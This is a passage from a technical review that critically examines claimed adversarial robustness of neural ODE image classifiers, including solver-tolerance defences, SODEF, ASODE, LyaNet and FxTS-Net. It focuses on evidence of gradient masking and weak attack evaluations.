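The 2019 study compared three kinds of network on MNIST and CIFAR-10. One was a ResNet with eight residual blocks, another had two residual blocks followed by an ODE block, and the third was an ODE-only network, in which one convolution prepares the image and the ODE block does nearly all the feature extraction. On CIFAR-10 the ODE-only network has 1.2 million parameters and the ResNet has 7.9 million. Carrara and colleagues trained the ODE networks with Dopri5 at a tolerance of $10^{-3}$, then varied the tolerance and attacked with ten PGD steps. The attack used the same tolerance as the defence, so these tests measure the effect of a coarse solver rather than the effect of a mismatch between the two tolerances.

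The table shows how often the attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 images that the network had classified correctly. The step size was 0.01, and the radii apply to each pixel value on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Network and tolerance | Clean error | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 7.3% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| ODE-only, $10^{-4}$ | 9.1% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| ODE-only, $10^{-3}$ | 9.2% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
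| ODE-only, $10^{-2}$ | 9.3% | 50% | 98% | 100% |
| ODE-only, $10^{-1}$ | 10.6% | 35% | 89% | 99% |
| ODE-only, 1 | 11.3% | 28% | 81% | 97% |

All the ODE rows use the same trained weights, so this comparison is cleaner than the one for SONet, where each solver had its own network. At radius 0.01, the coarse solver greatly improves robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about two points. At 0.03, which is close to the usual 8/255, robust accuracy with the coarse solver is at most about 17%. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Amini and colleagues keeps 49% against stronger attacks. The mixed network misclassified every attacked image at radius 0.03, whatever the tolerance.

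Carrara and colleagues suggest that coarse integration blurs the decision boundary and so attenuates the perturbation. In support, they found that the distance between the clean and attacked states during the solve was smaller at looser tolerances. But a weaker attack would have the same effect, since a perturbation in a badly chosen direction also moves the state less. The loose tolerance may well have weakened the attack. The paper describes using the adjoint method to compute gradients in training, and if PGD used it too, the backward solve was probably as coarse as the forward one.

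A transfer test would have helped here, with images crafted by PGD at tolerance $10^{-4}$, where the gradients should be good, and classified at tolerance 1. If more than 28% still fooled the network at radius 0.01, this would indicate that coarse gradients had weakened the attack at tolerance 1. None of the three studies ran this test with PGD.

### A detector that draws its tolerance at random

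In the second study, *Defending Neural ODE Image Classifiers from Adversarial Attacks with Tolerance Randomization*, Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues switched to the Carlini and Wagner attack. They attacked the first 5,000 test images of each dataset, excluding those the network already misclassified, and allowed 100 iterations in each of five rounds of the search for $c$.

When the attack and defence used the same tolerance, the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image at every tolerance from $10^{-4}$ to 1, but it needed larger changes as the tolerance grew. The reported mean change rises from $2.2\times10^{-5}$ to $13.7\times10^{-5}$. These values are labelled as Euclidean distances but are too small for that, and are probably mean squared differences. If so, the typical change per pixel value grows from about 1.2/255 to 3/255.

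On MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% at a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ to 69.7% at a tolerance of 1. The attack could change an image by any amount, so a successful change always existed, such as turning a 3 into an 8. Its failure on 30% of the images therefore shows that the search failed, not that the model was robust. Misleading gradients are an obvious possible cause. This failure is closely related to sign 3.

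The defence lets the defender's solver tolerance differ from the attacker's. The attacker crafts every image at $10^{-3}$, the training value, and the defender draws a tolerance between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-1}$, uniformly on a logarithmic scale. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked images was lowest when the defender's tolerance was near $10^{-3}$ and rose to about 60% near $10^{-1}$, while accuracy on clean images stayed around 90%.

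Carrara and colleagues detect adversarial images by varying the solver's tolerance. Their detector runs the solver 20 times per image, each time at a random tolerance, and rejects the image if too few of the resulting classifications agree. The strictest version, which requires all 20 to agree, accepted 92.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 15% of adversarial ones.

These numbers hold for an attacker who knows the weights and the training tolerance but doesn't know about the detector. The study leaves attacks on the detector to future work. It cites a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner as evidence that randomness is a powerful defence, but in that paper they bypassed ten detection methods. The one most similar to this detector was based on random dropout.

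### When the attacker varies the tolerance too

The third study, *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural ODE Image Classifiers* (Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues, 2022), lets the attacker choose the solver's tolerance. It runs the Carlini and Wagner attack at five tolerances and classifies the resulting images at the same five. Each cell below is the share of adversarial CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly.

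| Attack tolerance | Test $10^{-4}$ | Test $10^{-3}$ | Test $10^{-2}$ | Test $10^{-1}$ | Test 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 0% | at most 7.9% | 49.4% | 62.4% | 64.4% |
| $10^{-3}$ | 23.1% | 0% | 48.7% | 63.1% | 66.2% |
| $10^{-2}$ | 47.6% | 47.3% | 0% | 61.0% | 62.2% |
| $10^{-1}$ | 55.6% | 55.9% | 52.8% | 0% | 52.1% |
| 1 | 59.0% | 58.7% | 57.5% | 54.1% | 0% |

On MNIST, the highest share was 78.3%, for images crafted at tolerance 1 and classified at $10^{-3}$. The diagonal entries are zero because the study excluded any image on which the attack failed at the tolerance used to craft it. This excluded no CIFAR-10 images, since the attack never failed on them.

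A new but fixed tolerance therefore gives no protection on CIFAR-10 once the attacker knows it. Choosing the tolerance at random protects better. If the defender drew one of the five values with equal probability, an attacker who always used $10^{-4}$, the best single choice on this grid, would fail on about 37% of the images. On MNIST the attacker's best choice is $10^{-3}$, and the attack would fail on about 29% of the images on which it succeeded at that tolerance.

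Even that remainder is probably due more to the attack than to the network. Images crafted at a tolerance of $10^{-3}$ fail 23.1% of the time at $10^{-4}$, although both settings track the exact trajectory closely. A difference that small can restore the correct label only if the image was barely over the decision boundary. The study gives the attack's iterations, search rounds and learning rates but no value for $\kappa$, which suggests $\kappa$ was left at the usual zero. An attacker facing this defence would raise $\kappa$ and accept a slightly larger change to the image, as in the cat example.

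The other natural attack is to average the gradient over many tolerances, just as the attacks on DiffPure averaged over noise draws. Nobody in this line of work tried it. Carrara and colleagues only hypothesise that beating the detector would take a high attack budget, because one image would have to work across a wide range of tolerances. With 20 tolerances per step, the 500 gradient computations per image become 10,000, which is feasible for a network with 1.2 million parameters. The network also seems to classify most clean images the same way across tolerances, since its accuracy hardly changes, so an image pushed well past the decision boundary at one tolerance has a good chance of being past it at the others.

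Standard AutoAttack would not be enough, because it is a poor test of random defences. *Noisy Learning for Neural ODEs Acts as a Robustness Locus Widening* (2022) warns that it is also a poor test of neural ODEs in general. Until someone runs the averaged attack, the 15% miss rate applies only to attackers who don't know about the detector.

### Choosing the Runge–Kutta method

The tolerance is not the only setting a designer can vary. Gusak, Daulbaev and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Solver for Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, varied the formula of the solver, mostly with a fixed number of steps. The simplest family evaluates $f$ twice per step and has one free parameter $u$ between 0 and 1. Leaving out the dependence on time, a step is

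$$k_1=f(z),\qquad k_2=f(z+uh\,k_1),\qquad z'=z+h\Big[\Big(1-\tfrac{1}{2u}\Big)k_1+\tfrac{1}{2u}\,k_2\Big]$$

The midpoint rule has $u=1/2$ and Heun's method has $u=1$. All methods in the family are second-order accurate, and they give the same result when $f$ is linear, so the choice of $u$ affects the result only when $f$ is nonlinear.

Robust accuracy nevertheless depended on $u$. Gusak and colleagues trained networks adversarially with FGSM on MNIST and found that the differences between three values of $u$, averaged over nine random seeds, persisted throughout training. On CIFAR-10, the same values of $u$ gave the best accuracy under FGSM at every radius they tried. Numerical precision doesn't seem to be the reason, because $u=2/3$, which minimises the solver's leading error term, brought no gain.

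They then drew a new $u$ for every training epoch from a narrow normal distribution, hoping for a network that depends less on its solver. They call this solver smoothing. The gains on CIFAR-10, over three seeds, are small:

| Training | Radius | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 33.02 ± 1.08% | 31.81 ± 1.03% |
| With solver smoothing | 2/255 | 33.64 ± 0.73% | 32.78 ± 0.65% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 40.86 ± 0.26% | 36.13 ± 0.13% |
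| Adversarial, with solver smoothing | 8/255 | 41.39 ± 0.01% | 36.37 ± 0.15% |

Without adversarial training, both differences are smaller than the baseline's standard error. Only the 0.53-point gain under FGSM in the last row clearly exceeds the noise, and the corresponding gain under PGD is less than half as large.

These tests can't separate robustness from masking. PGD does more damage than FGSM, so sign 1 is absent, but the tests include neither a query-only attack to check for sign 2 nor a longer run to check for sign 4. The MNIST attack is also too short. It takes seven steps of 2/255 within a radius of 0.3, so it can move a pixel by at most 0.055 from where it starts, less than a fifth of that radius. The MNIST curves therefore rank resistance to a much smaller attack than the stated one.

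In the study's favour, the MNIST networks use automatic differentiation through a fixed-step solver. This rules out the adjoint's reconstruction errors and the moving steps suspected in SONet. The dependence on $u$ could therefore be real, for example if training with some formulas produces smoother networks.

By contrast, *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) found that accuracy under attack stayed fairly consistent across solvers. It tested several graph classifiers based on differential equations with Euler, symplectic Euler, RK4 and Dopri5, using a black-box attack that adds nodes to the graph. We would expect this result if the solver mattered mainly by spoiling gradients, because the attack doesn't use the model's gradients. But the study used citation graphs, which are very different from images, and did not vary $u$.

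### Inputs that slow the solver down

An adaptive solver shortens its steps when the estimated error is large, so an attacker can also target its running time. In *AntiNODE*, Haque, Chen and colleagues (2023) worked out how the latency of a neural ODE depends on its input and used this to craft images that force extra computation. The attack need not change the label, so measuring robust accuracy can fail to reveal it.

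Haque and colleagues tested two datasets and three solvers and report an efficiency loss of up to 335%. Efficiency cannot fall by more than 100%, and Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, read the figure as latency 335% above that of ordinary inputs, or 4.35 times as long. The images that slowed the networks also transferred between solvers and architectures. Haque and colleagues take this as a sign that an attacker could craft them on a substitute network without access to the real one.

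Whether a fourfold slowdown matters depends on the system around the network. Gu and colleagues list the slack before a deadline, the network's share of the total delay, and any timeouts already in place. A fixed-step solver avoids this attack because it takes the same number of steps for every image. The random-tolerance detector is more exposed than a single run because it solves the equation 20 times, with some tolerances close to $10^{-5}$. For Dopri5, the number of steps grows roughly with the fifth root of the inverse tolerance, so a run at $10^{-5}$ needs about 2.5 times as many steps as one at $10^{-3}$, even without an attack.

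Gu and colleagues propose work budgets as a general defence. A work budget caps the work that may enter a computationally intensive stage. For a neural ODE, it would limit how many times the solver evaluates $f$. If the solver reaches the limit before time $T$, the system has to reject the image or finish with longer steps. Longer steps amount to a looser tolerance, so an attacker who can exhaust the budget can also influence which numerical function classifies the image.

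## SODEF and the use of stable equilibrium points

Carrara and colleagues changed only the solver, whereas Kang and colleagues tried to improve the learned dynamics. They train their network, SODEF, so that the features of each clean image lie near an equilibrium (a state where $f$ is zero) that attracts nearby states. If an attack shifts the features only slightly, the flow should carry them back before they reach the classifier. Adding SODEF to an adversarially trained network at first seemed to raise robust accuracy by almost five points, but under an attack that ignores the ODE block, accuracy was lower with SODEF than without it.

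### From an equilibrium to three penalties

Take an equilibrium $z^*$ and a small deviation $u=z-z^*$. Close to $z^*$ the function $f$ is nearly linear, so

$$\frac{du}{dt}\approx J\,u,\qquad J=\nabla f(z^*)$$

The solutions of the linear equation are sums of terms that grow or shrink like $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $J$. If all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, every deviation decays to zero.

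The Hartman–Grobman theorem extends this to the full equation. If no eigenvalue has a real part of zero, then in some neighbourhood of $z^*$ a continuous, invertible change of coordinates turns the true trajectories into those of the linear equation. An equilibrium that passes the eigenvalue test is therefore asymptotically stable.

Computing eigenvalues for every training image would be slow, so they use a cheaper test that needs only the entries of $J$. By the Levy–Desplanques theorem, all eigenvalues have negative real parts if every diagonal entry is negative and larger in size than the rest of its row combined:

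$$J_{ii}<0,\qquad |J_{ii}|>\sum_{j\neq i}|J_{ij}|$$

For example, the matrix with rows $(-3,1)$ and $(2,-4)$ passes the test, and its eigenvalues are $-2$ and $-5$. The matrix with rows $(-1,5)$ and $(0,-1)$ fails although both its eigenvalues are $-1$. Passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for stability.

SODEF's training imposes three constraints, each averaged over the features $Z$ that the extractor produces:

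$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(Z)\|\le\epsilon,\qquad \mathbb{E}\,[J_{ii}(Z)]<0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[|J_{ii}(Z)|-\sum_{j\neq i}|J_{ij}(Z)|\Big]>0$$

The first condition keeps the features close to equilibrium, and the other two require the ODE's Jacobian to have a negative, dominant diagonal. In practice, SODEF adds these conditions to the training loss as penalties.

The last component is a final layer that stays fixed during training. It holds one unit vector $v_i$ per class and scores class $i$ by the inner product of $v_i$ with $z(T)$. Kang and colleagues choose vectors that point as far apart as possible. For $k$ classes, the largest inner product between two different vectors cannot be lower than $1/(1-k)$, and there is always a set in which every pair reaches this value. The vectors are then 120 degrees apart for three classes and about 96 degrees apart for ten. Because clean features barely move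 inside the ODE block, the extractor has to learn to spread the classes out, which leaves room between their equilibria.

### What the constraints leave open

An average can be negative while most of its terms are positive. In one dimension, if the slope of $f$ is $-10$ at one feature and $+1$ at nine others, the average is $-0.1$. This satisfies the second constraint, but the flow amplifies small deviations at nine of the ten features. SODEF seems to do better than this in practice. Kang and colleagues plot the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at $z(0)$ in their supplement. All of them have negative real parts for SODEF, whereas many have positive real parts for a plain ODENet.

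Even a perfect Jacobian does not determine the size of the region of attraction. The equation $dz/dt=-z(1-z/r)$ has an equilibrium at 0 with slope $-1$ for every positive $r$, but any state above $r$ moves away from it. The constraints do not distinguish $r=0.01$ from $r=100$, although the first would be useless against an attacker and the second might be excellent. The defence needs the region to contain every set of features that an attacker can reach, and no term in the training loss encourages this.

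The features of real images cause a further difficulty because they fill whole regions of feature space instead of sitting at a few isolated points. If $f$ were zero throughout such a region, every state in it would be an equilibrium and none would attract its neighbours. Kang and colleagues prove this themselves, and so they require $f$ to be small at the features rather than zero. They then show that a suitable $f$ exists when the features form separate clusters. In each cluster they pick one centre $c$ and set

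$$f(z)=-\beta\,(z-c)$$

with $\beta>0$ small enough to satisfy the first constraint. The proof works however small $\beta$ is, and this is its weakness. If the features lie at an average distance of 1 from their centre and $\epsilon=0.01$, then $\beta$ can be at most 0.01. Over an end time of $T=5$, a perturbation shrinks by a factor of $e^{-0.05}$, or about 5%. The first constraint thus limits the damping that the other two are supposed to produce, unless training squeezes each cluster tightly around its centre.

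Requiring diagonal dominance everywhere would not solve the problem either. If the condition held at every state in a convex region, the largest coordinate of the gap between any two trajectories inside it would always shrink. The gap between two equilibria is constant, so the region could contain only one. A model with separate equilibria for cats and dogs must therefore have states between them where the condition fails, and an attacker would try to reach those states.

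SODEF leaves the feature extractor unprotected, as does every design that places the ODE block after it. In an undefended network, a small change to the pixels can move the features of a cat image well into the region that flows to the dog equilibrium. The flow then moves them further from the correct class, and stronger damping increases confidence in the wrong prediction. Later designs, such as Zubov-Net, are meant to shape these regions for each class.

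Kang and colleagues tested the ODE block without the extractor by applying FGSM directly to the features. At a radius of 0.5, SODEF kept 59.9% accuracy, compared with 18.5% for a plain ODENet and 0% for a network without an ODE block. The block resists a one-step attack on its own input, but an attacker who perturbs the image can take more steps and use the extractor to amplify the perturbation.

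### The gains under PGD

For the main CIFAR-10 test, Kang and colleagues placed the ODE block after a normally trained network with about 95% clean accuracy. Under PGD, SODEF's accuracy was 55.59% and TisODE's was 3.80%. They report a largest gain over TisODE of 52.54 points, but these two figures differ by 51.79. The attack is the same crude one they used to retest TisODE.

Their own transfer test casts doubt on the 55.59%. When they crafted images on a different network and fed them to SODEF, accuracy fell to about 34%. An attacker who cannot see the defended network should do worse than one who can, so this is a variant of sign 2. They cite the theory of adaptive steps in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* as an explanation, but their supplement contains evidence against it. Under FGSM, SODEF kept 68.05% accuracy with an adaptive fifth-order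 Runge–Kutta solver and between 69.50% and 70.86% with three solvers that took fixed steps of 0.05. If the adaptive steps were misleading the attack, fixed steps should have lowered the accuracy. According to Lee and Kim, SODEF's original evaluation computed gradients with the adjoint method. This is a more likely cause, since strong damping can make those gradients inaccurate even with fixed steps.

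To rule out gradient masking, Kang and colleagues ran a second transfer test on a simplified SODEF with $f(z)=-CC^\top z$, where $C$ is a trainable 10-by-10 matrix. The direct attack left 29.2% accuracy, while images transferred from two other networks left 43.9% and 51.3%. Direct attacks should be stronger than transferred ones when gradients are not masked, so they concluded that the ODE block does not mask gradients. But the simplified block is linear, so the adjoint's reconstruction errors cannot corrupt the gradient, as in the one-dimensional check of DiffPure. The test therefore cannot show whether those errors mask gradients in the full SODEF. The simplified model also shows how little the equilibrium theory explains, since a full-rank $C$ leaves only one equilibrium, at $z=0$, and it attracts every class.

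Experiments on the simplified version also show where its robustness comes from. All four networks in this table use a ResNet-18 as the extractor, and PGD attacks each one using that network's own gradients.

| ODE block | Final layer | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | trainable | 93.6% | 2.6% |
| none | fixed class vectors | 91.5% | 20.5% |
| stable, linear | trainable | 91.3% | 5.6% |
| stable, linear | fixed class vectors | 91.5% | 29.2% |

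The fixed final layer alone adds 18 points, and the stable ODE block alone adds 3. Together they add almost 27, so the block contributes more when the class vectors are fixed, but most of the gain does not require a differential equation. Even the 20.5% may be partly due to the weak attack.

The clearest warning comes from a table of results for different end times. The network is again a SODEF on an extractor trained without attacked images, and the attacker can change the image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5. APGD is AutoAttack's version of PGD, used here with the cross-entropy loss.

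| End time $T$ | APGD | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.52% | 26.95% | 73.95% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 8.59% | 95.05% | 80.30% | 3.34% |
| 6 | 12.59% | 95.00% | 80.62% | 4.52% |
| 7 | 73.05% | 94.92% | 81.30% | 24.22% |
| 8 | 92.41% | 95.10% | 80.86% | 80.16% |
| 10 | 92.67% | 95.02% | 85.55% | 82.81% |

At $T=5$, SODEF's accuracy under AutoAttack is 3.34%. Li and colleagues report using the same end time for the PGD comparison, in which SODEF kept 55.59%. The PGD attack was not limited to smaller perturbations. Even on the stricter reading of the radius, about 5/255, changing every pixel value by that much gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.1. Much of the high score must therefore be due to the choice of attack.

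Kang and colleagues conclude from the table that SODEF performs well once the end time is long enough. Between $T=6$ and $T=8$, accuracy under APGD rises by 80 points, but accuracy under Square changes by only a quarter of a point. If the longer flow had made the network that much more robust, Square should have become less effective too. The gradients probably stopped being useful. From $T=8$ on, Square lowers accuracy more than APGD does, which is sign 2, and from $T=5$ on, accuracy under FAB equals clean accuracy. An easy check would be to craft adversarial images at $T=5$, where APGD still works, and classify them at $T=10$.

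The 82.81% is also implausibly high. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists 84.97% as the best score for this attack size, achieved by a very large adversarially trained network. SODEF would have come within about two points of that without training on any attacked images.

### SODEF on top of adversarial training

Kang and colleagues also presented SODEF as an addition to other defences. In that setting the extractor already resists attack, so the features move less and have a better chance of staying inside a region of attraction. They took a network trained with TRADES, froze its weights and trained SODEF behind it. Kang and colleagues report these results under AutoAttack at 8/255:

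| Attack | TRADES | TRADES with SODEF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.48% | 85.18% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 56.08% | 70.90% |
| APGD, targeted | 53.70% | 64.15% |
| FAB | 54.18% | 82.92% |
| Square | 59.12% | 62.21% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 53.69% | 57.76% |

The rows above the four-point gain look wrong, even though the gain itself looks modest and believable. Square is the weakest attack on the TRADES network but the strongest on SODEF, which is sign 2 again. The full set of four attacks finds almost no errors on the TRADES network that targeted APGD missed, but on SODEF it lowers accuracy more than four points below the best single attack. Each attack on SODEF is evidently missing adversarial examples that another one finds, so a better search would probably find more.

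Kang and colleagues ran a transfer test here too. They attacked the TRADES network with AutoAttack and gave the resulting images to SODEF, which classified 61.94% of them correctly. SODEF's accuracy was higher than under the direct attack, which seemed to rule out masking.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) found the flaw in this test in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. AutoAttack returns the original image if the attack fails or if the network had already misclassified the image. Going by the table, the attack succeeded against the TRADES network on about 32% of the test images, so the other 68% reached SODEF unaltered. AutoAttack also stops altering an image as soon as the predicted label changes, which leaves the altered images barely over the decision boundary. If SODEF classifies the unaltered images much as TRADES does, it recovered the right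 label for about a quarter of the altered ones, and a small shift in the boundary is enough to produce that recovery.

Croce and colleagues repeated the transfer with a better attack. They ran APGD on the TRADES network for 100 iterations with three losses, and kept raising the loss even after the label changed. They passed every resulting image to SODEF, including those that had not fooled TRADES. On 1,000 test images, SODEF kept 52.2% accuracy, while the TRADES network alone kept 53.9%. The difference is only 17 images, so it's weak evidence that SODEF does harm, but the result shows no gain either. SODEF also took twice as long to classify an image.

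The same thing happened with a WideResNet-70-16, one of the most robust networks then available. Kang and colleagues attached SODEF to it and again froze the base weights apart from the final layer. RobustBench lists the result with 93.73% clean accuracy, 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a best known robust accuracy of 64.20%. The last figure counts an image as correct only if SODEF classifies it correctly under both AutoAttack and APGD transferred from the base network. The base network alone has 92.23% clean accuracy and a best known robust accuracy of 66.56%. SODEF therefore raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points but lowered robust accuracy by 2.4 points, although AutoAttack alone had suggested a gain of 4.7.

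| Base network and attack size | Base alone | SODEF, direct AutoAttack | SODEF, transferred AutoAttack | SODEF, transferred APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 8/255 | 53.69% | 57.76% | 61.94% | 52.2% |
| TRADES, Euclidean 0.5 | 59.42% | 67.75% | 66.8% | 58.2% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 8/255 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 73.38% | 64.20% |

The transferred attack does not use gradients through the ODE block, so the adjoint, the step sizes and any vanishing gradients in the block do not affect it. It is far from the strongest attack available because it does not use SODEF's weights. The figures in the last column are therefore upper limits, and an attack with accurate gradients through the whole network could lower them.

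It is unclear why SODEF raised accuracy under Square from 59.12% to 62.21%, since Square uses no gradients. However, Square does need the class scores to change noticeably when the image changes. In discussing another defence that pushes scores towards high confidence, Croce and colleagues point out that flat scores can hinder Square as well as PGD. A flow that drives features towards class centres could have the same effect. An attack that uses only the predicted label would have avoided this problem.

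### Making the image itself an equilibrium

Li and colleagues moved the ODE block in front of the classifier. In their network, ASODE, the image is the starting state, and the block should act as a denoiser, returning an attacked image to its clean original. Nothing can amplify the perturbation before it reaches the block, because no extractor comes first. They also let $f$ depend on time, which makes the equation non-autonomous, and constrained $f$ to change slowly.

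The time dependence requires more theory, because a time-varying equation can be unstable even if freezing it at any moment would make it stable. Li and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the equation changes slowly enough. Their proof assumes that every state converges exponentially to the equilibrium under each frozen equation. This assumption allows each frozen equation only one equilibrium, but ASODE needs a separate one for each clean image.

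Their main theorem has a similar problem. It states that if all clean images are asymptotically stable equilibria, then some radius $\delta$ exists such that any perturbed image within $\delta$ of a clean one converges to it as time goes to infinity. But the theorem gives no value for $\delta$, and the network stops at $T=5$. More seriously, Li and colleagues also assume that every clean image is surrounded by a ball of other clean images. All of these would then be equilibria, so the flow could not move any of them and none could attract the others. This is the continuum problem that Kang and colleagues had proved a year earlier, and it makes the theorem's premise impossible to satisfy.

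The constraint requires negative diagonal entries, but the penalty in the training loss, as Li and colleagues print it, decreases as the entries grow in absolute value. Strongly positive entries, which make an equilibrium repel nearby states, would lower the loss just as much. A separate term does encourage damping by training the block to map random neighbours of each training image back to that image. Any real denoising probably comes from this term, which resembles ordinary training on noisy images.

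Under PGD, ASODE kept 57.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 46.85% on MNIST, compared with 55.59% and 45.25% for SODEF. These gains are small, and the CIFAR-10 comparison may not be fair. Li and colleagues write that they re-implemented the baselines, but their SODEF figures match Kang and colleagues' figures to the second decimal place. Li and colleagues give the attack radius as 0.031, whereas Kang and colleagues used 0.1, apparently on rescaled pixels. Li and colleagues tested only FGSM and PGD, not AutoAttack, query-only attacks or the transfer attack that could have exposed SODEF's problem.

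*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) applies the same argument to a related task, using stable equilibria to detect images that belong to none of the training classes, even when an attacker has altered them. It repeats the theorem of Li and colleagues with nearly the same proof, including the unspecified $\delta$ and the infinite time.

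## LyaNet, FxTS-Net and Zubov-Net

SODEF and ASODE treat every clean image as an equilibrium, which cannot work if clean images fill whole regions of the space. LyaNet, FxTS-Net and Zubov-Net only require the state to end up somewhere that the classifier assigns to the correct class, so different pictures of cats can end at the same point. For this, all three use a Lyapunov function, a tool from control engineering for proving that a system settles down.

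### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function $V$ gives each state a number that works like a height. It is zero at the target $h^*$, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory:

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=\nabla V(h)\cdot f(h)<0\qquad\text{for } h\neq h^*$$

The condition involves only a state and its velocity, so we can check it at each state without solving the differential equation. For example, if $dz/dt=-z+z^3$ and $V=z^2$, the chain rule gives $dV/dt=-2z^2(1-z^2)$, which is negative for every $z$ between $-1$ and 1 except 0. All trajectories that start in that interval converge to 0, while those that start above 1 or below $-1$ diverge.

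The eigenvalue test behind SODEF shows that an equilibrium attracts some neighbourhood, but not how large that neighbourhood is. A Lyapunov function $V$ can give its size. If the Lyapunov condition holds wherever $V<c$, and the states with $V<c$ form a bounded set, then that whole set lies in the region of attraction.

### Stable dynamics can merge the classes

*Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks* argues that Lyapunov stability does not necessarily make a network robust. One reason is that a flow such as $dz/dt=-10z$ shrinks the margin between the classes as fast as it shrinks the attacker's perturbation.

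The paper proposes conservative Hamiltonian flows instead, which come from the physics of frictionless motion. The state has two halves, a position $q$ and a momentum $p$, and a learned energy $H$ drives both:

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial p},\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}$$

The two terms in $dH/dt$ cancel, so the energy never changes. Two states with different energies can therefore never converge to the same point, which preserves some of the information that separates the classes.

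These conservative flows also preserve volume, so a ball of perturbed states cannot shrink in every direction and may stretch badly in some. With $H=qp$, for example, the energy is constant but any gap in $q$ grows by a factor of 2.72 per unit of time. The paper therefore combines the conservative flow with Lyapunov stability, which keeps nearby states close without pulling them together. It reports that the combination substantially improved robustness on several graph benchmarks, where the attacker changes the features of nodes or the links between them. These results do not carry over directly to images.

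### LyaNet

Another way to keep the classes apart is to build the correct label into $V$. Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022), in *LyaNet*, use the classification loss itself:

$$V_y(h)=L(\psi(h),y),\qquad \nabla V_y(h)\cdot f(h,x,t)\le-\kappa V_y(h)$$

where $\psi$ is the output layer and $y$ the correct label. If the inequality holds along the whole trajectory, the loss at time $t$ is at most $e^{-\kappa t}$ times the loss at the start. With $\kappa=5$, it falls by a factor of about 148 by the end time of 1. Training penalises any amount by which the left side exceeds the right.

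For small state spaces, the method tests the inequality at randomly drawn states and times, so training doesn't need to run the ODE solver. About 500 draws were enough for a state with 100 dimensions. For very large state spaces, random draws would almost never land near the states the network reaches, so the method tests the inequality along actual trajectories instead.

In the version trained on random draws, the state has one coordinate per class and always starts at zero. A ResNet-18 takes the image as input and sets the velocity $f$. An adversarial perturbation therefore alters the velocity throughout the flow, much as it enters a DEQ at every iteration. This differs from an attack that displaces the starting state, which stable dynamics could correct.

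Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues prove a bound for this situation. Suppose that changing every pixel by at most $\bar\epsilon$ changes $dV_y/dt$ by at most $L\bar\epsilon$. The loss on the perturbed image then obeys $dV_y/dt\le-\kappa V_y+L\bar\epsilon$. If the guaranteed final loss on the clean image is $\delta$, solving this inequality shows that the classification stays correct as long as

$$\delta+\frac{L\bar\epsilon}{\kappa}\left(1-e^{-\kappa}\right)\le\log 2$$

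because a loss below $\log 2$ means that the correct class has more than half the probability. With $\kappa=5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the attack may change the loss's rate of fall by at most about 3. Nothing in the training limits $L$, which includes the sensitivity of the whole ResNet-18.

Raising $\kappa$ may not help, because $L$ may rise with it. For example, suppose the velocity is $f=\kappa(g(x)-h)$, where $g$ is an ordinary ResNet-18. Its sensitivity to the image is $\kappa$ times that of $g$, so $\kappa$ cancels from the ratio $L/\kappa$. If the state starts at zero, it reaches $(1-e^{-\kappa})\,g(x)$ at time 1. If the largest coordinate decides the class, the network gives every image, attacked or not, the same label as the undefended $g$, even though its dynamics converge quickly and stably.

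The measured gains were still large on small problems. On CIFAR-10, LyaNet was 41.03% accurate under a ten-step PGD attack (step size 2/255, radius 8/255), compared with 24.30% for the same architecture trained normally and 23.56% for a ResNet-18. The version trained on trajectories scored 8.97%, slightly below its baseline's 11.21%. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that its time steps were too coarse for the continuous-time theorem to apply.

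On CIFAR-100, LyaNet and the ResNet-18 have the same error rates to two decimal places, both on clean images (41.07%) and under this attack (91.08%). One row probably contains a copying error, but the plain neural ODE's error of 92.77% also suggests LyaNet gained little there.

Under a second attack, which limited the Euclidean size of the change to 127/255, LyaNet led the plain neural ODE by less than one percentage point. If the stated step size applies here too, the attack's ten steps can change the input by at most 20/255, less than a sixth of the limit. That would explain why even the undefended ResNet-18 kept 59.94% accuracy, and it would make the comparison nearly useless.

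### FxTS-Net

Exponential decay never quite reaches zero, but the classifier reads the state at a fixed time. Luo, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *FxTS-Net*, therefore require the state to arrive by a deadline. Their condition, known as fixed-time stability, is

$$\frac{dV}{dt}\le-\alpha_1V^{1+1/\mu}-\alpha_2V^{1-1/\mu},\qquad T_{\max}=\frac{\mu\pi}{2\sqrt{\alpha_1\alpha_2}}$$

with $\mu>1$ and positive $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. If the condition holds everywhere, $V$ reaches zero by $T_{\max}$ from any starting state. The first term dominates far from the target and brings even a very distant state close in a limited time. The second dominates near the target and finishes the job. With $\mu=2$ and $\alpha_2=1$, that term alone takes $V$ from 0.01 to exactly 0 in 0.2 units of time. The best settings in the paper, $\mu=2$, $\alpha_1=10$ and $\alpha_2=1$, give a deadline of 0.99, just inside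 the end time of 1.

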